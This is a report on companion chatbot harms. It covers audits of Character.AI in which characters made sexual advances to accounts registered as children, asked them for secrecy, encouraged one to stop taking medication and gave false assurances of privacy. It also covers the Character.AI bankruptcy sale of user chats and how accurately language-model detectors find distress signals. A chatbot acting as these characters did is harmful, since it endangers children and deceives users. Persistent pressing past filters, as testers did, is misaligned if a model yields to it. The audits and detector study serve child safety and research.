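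Character.AI's filters blocked some explicit messages, but the conversations continued anyway. An adult character can win a child's trust and ask for secrecy without using explicit words. False birth dates cannot explain the results, because every account was registered as a minor's and the testers repeated the ages in the chats. The operator had the information it needed, but the product failed to act on it.

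Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, produced with Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory, also reports harmful sexual role-play. It describes age gates and Character.AI's protections for teenagers as easy to get around. A Texas court filing from December 2024 describes explicit conversations between a character called "CEO" and accounts that gave their age as 13, according to PPC Land. The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots, which are general assistants, also engaged in sexual role-play with accounts labelled as underage, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*.

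### The exchange quoted in the bankruptcy

A public filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy seems to quote a conversation from the ParentsTogether audit. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the filing quotes a 21-year-old character named Kai and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children in any sale. They also warned that the company's chatbots had exposed young users to sexualised conduct and encouraged children to hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

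The original is almost certainly the audit's conversation between "Olivia", aged 12, and a character listed as "Sea Artist". In both accounts, the character was called Kai and gave his age as 21. In both, the filter blocked one of his messages during a sexual exchange, and he then urged the supposed child to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private.

No child took part, and the researcher prompted some of the exchange. Playing Olivia, she told Kai that she was ready to take things further. When she mentioned how young she was, the character replied that being young "doesn't mean you can't be ready". Because of the prompting, the exchange is weak evidence that the character would have approached a child who showed no interest. The prompting doesn't excuse the reply, because a responsible adult turns down a child's advances and a product open to children should too.

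### Availability and exposure

Audits can show that a child could have received such replies from a particular product at a particular time, but not how many children did receive them or how often. The ParentsTogether researchers selected the characters, dropped the dull ones and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. A child who uses Character.AI to write adventure stories might see far fewer harmful replies than the researchers did, and one who seeks out romantic characters might see more.

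A test of ChatGPT in October 2026 illustrates how much testers' persistence can affect results, although it did not cover sexual content. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, put 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, suicide and self-harm to each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Brinsa reports that the group judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Where the first answer was safe, the researchers spent up to 20 more minutes pressing for a harmful one, and the total rose to 98 (82%). OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products.

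Character.AI has more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). If 1% of the minors' accounts contained a sexual exchange, about 21,000 accounts would be affected; at 10%, the figure would be 210,000. The attorneys general say the stored chats include some in which characters drew children into explicit sexual conversations. Among the Replika reviewers, 21 identified themselves as minors, including one who claimed to be at elementary school. Some children therefore do seem to have been exposed to sexual content, but only someone with access to the logs could estimate how many. They could examine a random sample of conversations from minors' accounts, though this would miss children who had registered as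 adults.

The companies were already under pressure when the ParentsTogether audit appeared in September 2025. The previous month, 44 attorneys general had written to firms including Character Technologies, Replika, Chai and Meta, promising to use every part of their authority to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025). In October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It called its steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2026 it outlined stronger oversight of conversations. The company was also facing several lawsuits, so the audit may have had little to do with these changes. The audit's results describe the product as it was in mid-2025.

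### Telling role-play from abuse

Many adults want sexual role-play, and some pay for it. On a romance app, a detector that flagged every sexual message would mostly flag what customers had asked for. Banning such content can also upset users. According to 404 Media, some Replika users were distressed when the company removed flirting.

Even a refusal can be ambiguous, because a user's character may say "no" as part of a scene that the user is enjoying. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest a safeword that always stops the scene, along with limits that the user sets in advance and the chatbot remembers. They base these proposals on affirmative consent, which must be voluntary, informed, specific, easy to withdraw and not burdensome to give. A safeword would remove most of the ambiguity for experienced users, but someone who receives a sexual message five minutes after installing the app won't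 know it. The safer default is to treat a plain "stop" as real, because an adult loses only a few seconds if the chatbot pauses by mistake, while continuing by mistake repeats the behaviour behind the most common specific complaint in the Replika reviews.

An operator needs to consider age before consent, because sexual content has to stop if the user may be a minor, even when it is part of a fictional story. Some adults will object to being mistaken for children, and they will need a way to prove their age.

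Kieserman and colleagues found an unhealthy attachment in 18% of popular Character.AI personas. An adult may enjoy a jealous or threatening character as they would a dark novel. However, Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised the ParentsTogether researchers, warns that the power dynamics in these chats could teach teenagers bad norms about intimacy. That is plausible, but researchers can't test it in an audit without teenagers. An operator could still keep coercive personas away from minors with little loss to adults.

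### Signals of sexual or abusive behaviour

| Written by | Signal | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives an age under 18, or mentions a school year | An adult's fictional character, though sexual content should still stop |
| User | Says "no" or "stop", changes the subject or votes replies down | A line in an agreed adult scene, or dislike of the writing |
| Chatbot | Continues sexual content after a refusal | The user had clearly agreed that "no" was part of the story |
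| Chatbot | Makes advances in a friend, sibling or mentor setting | An adult user began the flirtation |
| Chatbot | Sends or requests intimate pictures without being asked | None |
| Chatbot | Plays down an age gap with a possible child | None in a romantic or sexual chat |
| Chatbot | Asks for secrecy, or for a move to a more private place | A surprise party, or a secret within an adult's story |
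| Chatbot | Insults or threatens the user | Banter or a villain's lines that an adult had invited |

To detect whether a chatbot persists after a refusal, an operator needs at least three messages: the chatbot's advance, the user's refusal and the chatbot's next reply. An operator who checked the last message alone would miss a mild advance that is objectionable only because the user has just said no.

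Requests for secrecy matter most when they come from the chatbot. Teenagers have ordinary reasons to keep things from their parents, but a chatbot has no good reason to ask a child to do so. These requests are also a useful signal of harms other than sexual content. In the ParentsTogether audit, a chatbot playing a Star Wars character encouraged a 13-year-old to stop taking prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents.

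## Loss of a companion and exposure of private chats

An operator can change or close a companion at any time, which may end a relationship that a user relies on. The operator also stores the chats, so a hacker, a careless employee or a new owner may gain access to everything the user confided.

### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the app without warning. Users could still talk to the same companion, but many felt that it had become someone else. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues found mourning and worse mental health after the change. Other users had complained for months about sexual advances they had refused, so the change probably came as a relief to them. A setting that each user controlled might have served both groups.

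Soulmate, another companion app, shut down later that year after giving users about a week's notice. Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Most described a complicated emotional loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and tried to rebuild their companion on another platform.

Users of general assistants can react the same way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some who protested described the old model as a friend.

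### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which an operator changed or ended a companion that people were already using. The cases cover 19 platforms, three of which (ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi) are general assistants. In 11 cases, the operator withdrew a service, character or model. In others, it newly limited how much people could chat, restricted topics or changed the underlying model. Safety, legal or similar outside rules contributed to 15 of the 30 cases, so measures meant to protect users can also cause this harm.

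The researchers rated each case as high or low on four risk factors:

- **Relational discontinuity** (22 high): the change removes or severely limits something that sustained the relationship.
- **Population vulnerability** (9 high): it directly affects children, people with a mental health condition or another vulnerable group.
- **Communication deficit** (20 high): the operator doesn't properly explain the change in advance.
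- **Transition-support deficit** (22 high): users get no practical help, such as a way to export chats or temporary access to the old model.

An operator can rate all four factors before making a change. When the company behind Moxie, a robot for children, ran out of money, it gave notice and released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. That shutdown rates high on discontinuity and vulnerability but low on the other two.

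To measure users' reactions, Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments about 19 of the cases, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Programs trained on mental health forums labelled each post for anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal expression. For each measure, the researchers fitted a model that in simplified form is

daily score = usual level + *b* × day + movements in control forums + θ × after + ψ × days since the change,

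where *after* is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on. The immediate jump is θ, and ψ is the change in the daily trend. The control forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help to account for events that affected Reddit as a whole.

| Comparison | Type of expression | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average disruption | Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
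| After an average disruption | Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| After an average disruption | Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| High against low relational discontinuity | Suicidal expression | +45.6% | +10% to +91% |
| High against low relational discontinuity | Loneliness | +35.2% | +3% to +77% |
| No transition support against some | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7% to +108% |

The average effects are small. If 2% of posts contained suicidal expression before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The 11.5% estimate is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero. Do and colleagues selected results by how likely the direction of the effect was to be correct, so some of the selected results have intervals that include zero.

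The differences between disruptions are larger, but they rest on only 19 cases, and few operators offered any transition support, so one or two unusual cases could strongly affect the results. The researchers found no clear effect of population vulnerability, but they had too few cases involving vulnerable populations to rule one out. Except where users lost access altogether, they included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the averages describe controversial changes, not product updates in general.

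The number of distressed posts can jump without the same people feeling worse. Upset users may have posted more while contented ones stayed quiet, or people who rarely posted may have come to complain. The programs may also have misclassified some posts about a companion's "death" as suicidal expression.

### Grief, anger and how long they last

Because Do and colleagues did not measure anger, they can't separate it from grief. They scored grief with a list of words drawn from more than 50,000 posts in grief forums, rating how positive (valence) and how emotionally intense (activation) the words were. Intensity rose by 0.23 standard deviations after an average disruption, but an angry complaint about the app would also use intense words.

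Posts were more positive after disruptions with high relational discontinuity than low, perhaps because people were sharing fond memories and farewells. They were more negative when the operator offered no transition support, but the intervals for both results include zero. The Soulmate users' own accounts are better evidence of grief, since people who describe a death are feeling more than annoyance at losing a feature. To separate grief from annoyance, researchers could have people label posts for mourning ("I miss her") and complaint ("I want a refund"), allowing both labels on one post.

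Some of the distress seems to fade within weeks. After the initial jump, the odds of stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the average jump would disappear in about 15 days (0.056 / 0.0038). The extra loneliness after disruptions without transition support would disappear in about 10 days. But the study followed forums for only 14 days, and it found no clear decline in anxiety or suicidal expression after an average disruption. It also cannot show whether individuals recovered or left the forum.

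Soulmate's users learned of the closure a week before it happened, so a model that uses the closing date as the start of the event may include some of their distress in the baseline. Warning people still seems worthwhile, because in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues summarise, people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end.

### What companions collect and how it gets out

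The records a companion app keeps can include more than the text of chats. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Character.AI's August 2025 privacy policy lists voice recordings and sensitive information inferred about users, and the company may train its models on this material. Characters that a user made public may stay on the site after the user deletes their account.

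Removing names from chats offers limited protection. A few months of messages about a person's job, illness and divorce may be enough to identify them, as a privacy analyst explains in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

Private chats can become public through hacking, unsecured servers or users' own mistakes. In October 2024, 404 Media reported that a hacker had stolen a database from Muah.ai, a site for creating AI partners, that listed email addresses alongside users' sexual fantasies. In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that the developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server unprotected, exposing about 43 million messages. That same year, search engines listed ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through links, and OpenAI withdrew the option that made this possible. Users can't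 replace the personal details exposed in a chat as they could a leaked password.

Some of the privacy problems that Replika users report are messages implying that the chatbot is watching them, which are not evidence of a leak. Some reviewers also complained that the chatbot asked for photos. These requests create a more concrete risk, because if a user sends an intimate picture, the operator has to protect it as well as the chat.

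Chatbots can also give users false reassurance about privacy. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that when testers asked a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist about privacy, it replied that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". A language model can generate this reply regardless of what the company does with the chats.

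### Character.AI's bankruptcy

When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no buyer offered to continue it. Smalley reports that about 12 million people use Character.AI each month and typically spend two hours a day on it. Many come for entertainment, but a closure could take companions away from a very large number of attached users at once.

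A closure would rate high on relational discontinuity by the disruption study's standards. It would probably rate low on the two deficits, since the company had announced the risk and let users export their data. However, an exported file only preserves the text and does not let users keep talking to the character.

On 4 November the bankruptcy court in Delaware approved rules for the sale. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* set a deadline of 24 November for bids and an auction on 1 December. Disney had already offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, but the offer excluded users' data and chats, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. To keep the platform running, the company needed another buyer, who would also want the accounts.

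### The dispute over the privacy policy

A bankrupt American company can generally sell customer data unless its privacy policy forbids the transfer. If the policy does forbid it, the court must bring in a consumer privacy ombudsman to review the sale, as *Privacy During Bankruptcy Proceedings* explains. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). There is some support for this in a copy of the policy that ConductAtlas captured in May 2026, which allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a "sale of company assets", though that clause did not specifically mention chats.

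The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, objected on 27 October. In the filing, the Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while already trying to sell its assets. The Trustee also quoted a chatbot's promise to a user: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, including that the buyer honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 October, the judge indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules. The company then filed a standard sale contract that contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*,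 2026). Any protection would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's final order.

The states did win an independent review. The judge first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman and later ordered the appointment of one, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert.

On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million plus some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the proposed sale included IP addresses, location data and the internal risk scores of users whom the company had flagged. Records created for safety monitoring can therefore be included in a sale. The agreement did not require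 the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use or resell the data.

By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats created by minors. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

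### The sale in December

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the buyer, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

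The company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will run the platform and users need their old chats. That is a fair reason to transfer current users' chats, since a companion without its history might feel like a stranger, but it doesn't justify transferring the chats of people who stopped using the app two years ago. The company could ask each user to agree to the transfer, as a privacy analyst recommends in Smalley's article. Attached users would have a strong reason to agree, and the company could delete the chats of anyone who did not reply after a long notice period.

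Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main objections, but children who signed up with a false birth date will count as adults, and some adults' accounts may contain chats they wrote before they turned 18. Jones also points out that the company has used chats to train its models, which may retain personal information after the company deletes the original messages. In their filing, the states asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy such models.

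A ruling in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe suggests how the Delaware court might decide, though it is not binding there. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the ruling held that bankruptcy law does not broadly override state privacy law, and that the relevant policy is the one in force on the day of filing. The judge still approved the sale. If the Delaware court reasons the same way, Character.AI's July policy will apply, however recent it was, but the states can still argue that their own laws forbid the transfer.

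### Signals in messages and in the company

An operator can detect some distress after an update by comparing each user's messages with that user's earlier ones. The comparison should cover many users, because one person may complain after a bad day, but hundreds of complaints on the same afternoon suggest that the update caused them.

| Warning | Where it appears | Possible harmless explanation |
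|---|---|---|
| User mourns the companion or writes that it has become someone else | Messages | A complaint about writing quality |
| User repeatedly tests whether it remembers their shared past | Messages | Curiosity about a new feature |
| User tries to rebuild the companion from old chats | Messages, on the new platform | An experiment with another app |
| Chatbot promises that nobody else will read the chat | Messages | None, unless the product really guarantees it |
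| Operator plans to remove a model or feature without notice or an export tool | Release plans | An urgent safety fix |
| Operator widens its right to share or sell data | Privacy policy | Clearer wording for an existing practice |
| Operator is looking for a buyer or running out of money | Company accounts and court filings | A sale that leaves users' terms unchanged |
| Outsiders can reach the chat database | Security tests | A decoy with no real data |

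A program that reads conversations will miss the last four, however accurate it is. To catch them, someone has to check release plans, contracts and servers, preferably someone with the authority to delay a change. Users usually can't do this themselves. For example, people who confided in Character.AI in July 2026 had no obvious way of knowing that the company was looking for a buyer, and their chats from that month are now part of the sale.

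## Detecting the signals automatically

Operators can't pay people to read millions of chats a day, so they need software to find signals at that scale. Word filters miss hints and wrongly flag song lyrics, so newer detectors use a language model to check whether a message fits a written description of the signal.

### How a detector works

Building a detector takes five steps:

1. Researchers define the signal in writing, with examples of messages that count and messages that don't.
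2. A program takes the target message and adds some of the messages around it. "I can't do this any more" means one thing after a complaint about a crossword and another after a week of messages about a divorce.
3. A language model compares the target message with the definition and answers yes or no, or gives a score.
4. If the model gives a score, a cutoff turns it into a yes or a no. A higher cutoff means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.
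5. People label a sample of messages without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels.

The number of messages a tool flags as suicidal depends on its definition. The tool that Moore and colleagues used on the chat logs of 19 people with signs of delusion counts a user's message as suicidal only if it explicitly states a present or future wish, intention or plan. Past intentions, song lyrics and phrases like "I died laughing" don't count. This suits researchers who want a reliable tally, but it misses the hints through which many people first mention suicide. A crisis monitor would need a broader definition, which would raise more false alarms.

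### Measuring the mistakes

Moore and colleagues tested their tool on 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each of its 28 behaviours. Three people judged each message, and the majority found the behaviour in 25 of them. The tool flagged 19 of those 25, along with 30 messages in which the majority had not found the behaviour.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all messages that really contain the behaviour | 25 / 280 = 9% |
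| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 19 / 49 = 39% |
| Recall | Share of real cases that the detector finds | 19 / 25 = 76% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless messages that the detector flags | 30 / 255 = 12% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.51 |

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector that flagged all 280 messages would have perfect recall but an F1 of 0.16.

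Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of a tool's performance when a signal is rare. The tool was 87% accurate on these messages, but a program that never flagged anything would have been 91% accurate.

### Three published designs

Besides Moore and colleagues' tool, two sets of detectors cover many of the signals found in companion chats. Nguyen and colleagues built one set to find signs of emotional reliance in conversations with companion apps. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, a set of classifiers for emotional cues in conversations with a general assistant.

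| | Moore and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Mostly ChatGPT | Replika and Character.AI | ChatGPT |
| Signals | 28, in user and chatbot messages | 14, in user messages | 25, in conversations, single messages or exchanges |
| Context | Three earlier messages | Up to five earlier and five later messages | Earlier messages, or the whole conversation |
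| Answer | Score from 0 to 10 | Yes or no | Yes, no or unsure |
| Human check | 560 messages, three people each | 114 conversations, three to five people each | A small internal set of examples |

### A score from 0 to 10

Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label each message. The model had to write a short reason, quote the words that supported it and then give a score from 0 (behaviour clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakable). A reviewer can see from the quotes which words caused an alarm. For most behaviours, a score of seven or more counted as present. The team raised the cutoff to nine for behaviours involving suicide, self-harm or violence, and for a few others, to avoid false alarms. An operator watching for emergencies might want to lower the cutoff instead, since missing a suicide plan is worse than making an unnecessary check.

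The full test used 560 messages, made up of the 280 random ones and 280 that the tool had flagged. The tool and the human majority agreed on 77.9% of them. They would have agreed on about 49% by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.566. The three people's agreement with one another was 0.613 on a version of kappa for several labellers. The tool therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, though their own agreement was only modest.

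On the full test, precision was 61% and recall 96%. The recall figure is too high because half of the messages were chosen because the tool had flagged them, so few of those could be cases it had missed. The 76% recall on the random messages is a fairer estimate, but they included only 25 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 89%.

Precision also varied widely between behaviours. People accepted 13 of the 14 alarms for a chatbot claiming to be sentient and 11 of the 12 for a chatbot expressing romantic interest. They accepted only 4 of the 13 alarms for a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user, and all three people never agreed that the same message showed this behaviour. The tool flagged it in 37.5% of chatbot messages in the logs, which is probably too high.

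The tool flagged 214 of the 391,562 messages for suicidal or violent thoughts by users, the most sensitive categories. This was few enough for two of the researchers to read them all carefully. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). They did not read the messages the tool left unflagged, so nobody knows how many it missed.

The chatbots' replies to those messages did not get the same treatment. The finding that chatbots encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9% of suicidal messages depends on a label that people accepted in only 3 of 10 test cases. One of the rejected cases was a mystical passage about resurrection. The label is probably more reliable for replies to suicidal messages, because real cases are more common there than in the logs as a whole, but the test did not examine those replies separately.

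Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. Given these results, an operator should not use it to restrict someone's account unless a person has checked the result.

### Fourteen yes-or-no detectors

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each of their 14 reliance behaviours and tested each one with three open models: Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7. They ran the models on their own computers, so the donated chats never went to an outside company. The detectors could use up to five messages after the target message. A live monitor that doesn't wait for later messages might do somewhat worse.

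For every message that contained a given behaviour, the test included four that did not. Half of those contained a different reliance behaviour, which made them harder to distinguish from messages with the target behaviour. The fixed 1:4 ratio allowed a fair comparison between common and rare behaviours, but it made every behaviour much more common in the test than in real chats.

The researchers tried 24 versions of each detector, each using one of the three models or a majority vote among them, one of three kinds of prompt, and either step-by-step reasoning or none. A behaviour met their standard if at least one version reached an F1 of 0.70 and a macro-F1 of 0.80. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the messages that contain the behaviour and one for recognising those that don't.

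Twelve of the 14 behaviours met the standard. The table gives the best version for nine of the 14.

| Behaviour | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conversations containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity claims | 100% | 92% | 0.96 | 5 |
| Attachment distress | 96% | 96% | 0.96 | 2 |
| Emotional deference | 100% | 87% | 0.93 | 13 |
| Parasocial trust | 89% | 94% | 0.91 | 22 |
| Share private life | 79% | 91% | 0.85 | 35 |
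| Emotional dependence | 79% | 78% | 0.78 | 16 |
| Genuine companion | 63% | 79% | 0.70 | 58 |
| No need to talk to others | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| Compulsive return | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

No version found any case of the last two behaviours. Their best macro-F1 was 0.444, which a program would score on this test by always answering no. The donated chats contained only five examples of one and one of the other, so the researchers had almost nothing to show the models or test them on. People also agreed less about compulsive return than about any of the other 13 behaviours (alpha = 0.53). These two behaviours are among the most direct signs of lost human contact and lost control, so failing to detect them is more serious than it looks from the count of 12 successes out of 14.

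The successful detectors' scores are also somewhat too high. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 24 versions using the same messages on which they report its score, so some of the winning versions will have scored well partly by luck. A detector with a near-perfect score for a behaviour that appeared in two conversations may only be recognising how those two people write.

Detection varied widely between models. Given the same definition, without examples or step-by-step reasoning, Gemma found 74% of the messages showing emotional dependence and GLM found 15%. An operator that replaces the model in a detector therefore needs to retest the detector, even if the instructions stay the same.

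### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

Phang and colleagues' classifiers work in two stages. Five broad classifiers first check a conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one gives a positive result, the program runs the narrower classifiers linked to it. Of the 20 narrower classifiers, 12 assess the user's messages, six assess the chatbot's and two assess an exchange between them. One checks whether the user is seeking support, for example, and another checks whether the chatbot calls the user "honey" or "sweetie". The classifiers' prompts are public, so other researchers can test or adapt them.

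Most ChatGPT conversations have little emotional content, so skipping the second stage for them saves a lot of computing. However, the narrow classifiers cannot recover cases that the broad ones missed. If the first stage finds 80% of real cases and the second finds 90% of those, the whole system finds 72%.

In the basic design, a conversation counts as positive if any of its messages does, so false alarms become more likely as conversations get longer. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. This could make heavy users look more troubled than they are. Phang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and ran an analysis that adjusts for length. For their main study of everyday ChatGPT use, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole instead.

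The classifiers made about 36 million judgements, and nobody read the conversations. This protected users' privacy but meant the researchers could not check individual errors. The results did correlate with users' survey answers, which gives some reason to trust the averages. The researchers present the classifiers as a way to describe patterns of use and expect them to misclassify some conversations.

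### OpenAI's estimates of how many users are affected

The most widely quoted figures on distress among chatbot users come from detectors that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the following estimates.

| Signal | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
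| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. The rows overlap because one person can show several signals. The two columns for suicide also measure slightly different things, since the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

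OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. A later rise or fall would therefore not by itself show that users' mental health had changed. Diel and colleagues noted in August 2026 that the figures come from OpenAI's own classifiers and that nobody outside the company had verified them.

### Why most alarms for a rare signal are false

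Suppose 0.15% of an operator's one million users, or 1,500 people, are planning suicide, as in OpenAI's estimate. A detector with 90% recall finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so only about 12% of its 11,335 alarms are correct.

With *p* as the base rate, *r* as the recall and *f* as the false-alarm rate,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

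When a signal is rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 12% to 13%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to about 57%, leaving about 1,000 false alarms.

OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. False alarms are a bigger problem when checking single messages than when checking users, because the signal is rarer in messages. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05% of messages, about 31% of the messages flagged by the better of the two detectors above would be flagged correctly.

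The same formula gives a more realistic idea of how Nguyen and colleagues' detectors would perform. In the 1:4 test, their best detector for emotional dependence had a precision of 79.3% and a recall of 77.5%. For every 100 messages that showed emotional dependence, it therefore correctly flagged 77.5. It also wrongly flagged about 20.2 of the 400 messages that didn't, a false-alarm rate of about 5.1%.

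In the donated chats, 178 of the 12,726 user messages (1.4%) showed emotional dependence. At that rate, the same detector would find about 138 of them and raise about 635 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 79% to about 18%.

The true precision may be higher than 18%, because the test contained so many difficult messages. Half of the test's negative examples showed another reliance behaviour, compared with about 8% of the messages without emotional dependence in the full collection. If every false alarm came from those difficult messages, the detector would raise only about 108 false alarms in the full collection, and its precision would be 56%. The true value is probably between 18% and 56%. Measuring it would require running the detector on every message or on a random sample.

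Even the detectors with 100% precision in the test could be much less precise in practice. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages could still wrongly flag about 1% of harmless messages in wider use. Emotional deference was found in only 0.7% of messages, so at that false-alarm rate, about 37% of the messages its detector flagged would actually show the behaviour.

False alarms can distort estimates of prevalence as well. If a detector flags a share *q* of users, the true share is

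*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If OpenAI's 0.15% were the share of users flagged by a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the true share would be about 0.056%, or roughly 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the recall nor the false-alarm rate, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has already corrected for such errors. A detector with few false alarms and poor recall would instead underestimate the true share.

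A second check can remove many false alarms. If a second detector had the same 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, passing the 11,335 alarms through it would leave 1,215 real cases and about 100 false ones. Precision would rise to 92%, but another 135 cases would be missed. In practice, two language models may well misread the same song lyric. Nguyen and colleagues found that a majority vote among three models did not consistently beat the best single model, as one would expect if their mistakes overlap. A human reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes, but people disagree too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to sensitive messages were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

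### What detectors misread

Roleplay is the largest untested problem for companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues excluded transcripts that were entirely roleplay, so their accuracy figures don't apply to such chats, which an operator like Character.AI can't exclude. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish roleplay from sincere statements, and still list this among its weaknesses. Telling the detector to ignore fiction is also risky, because it would miss the moment when a user starts to believe the story, as one participant in Moore and colleagues' study did.

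Irony causes a similar problem. "You're my only friend" may be a confession or a joke made after the chatbot gets a recipe wrong, and the words alone may not show which. This may be partly why treating the chatbot as a genuine companion had the lowest F1 of the 12 behaviours that met the standard. Nguyen and colleagues point out that affection and concern for a chatbot can look just like ordinary friendly language. More context helps with some jokes, but a user with a dry sense of humour may still trigger false alerts for months.

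A detector that doesn't recognise a community's dialect or slang may flag harmless messages and miss worrying ones. "I'm dead" often means that something was funny, while "unalive" is a common substitute for "kill" among people used to avoiding filters. Moore et al. and Nguyen et al. report accuracy for each behaviour but not for each dialect, so an average could hide much worse results for some groups.

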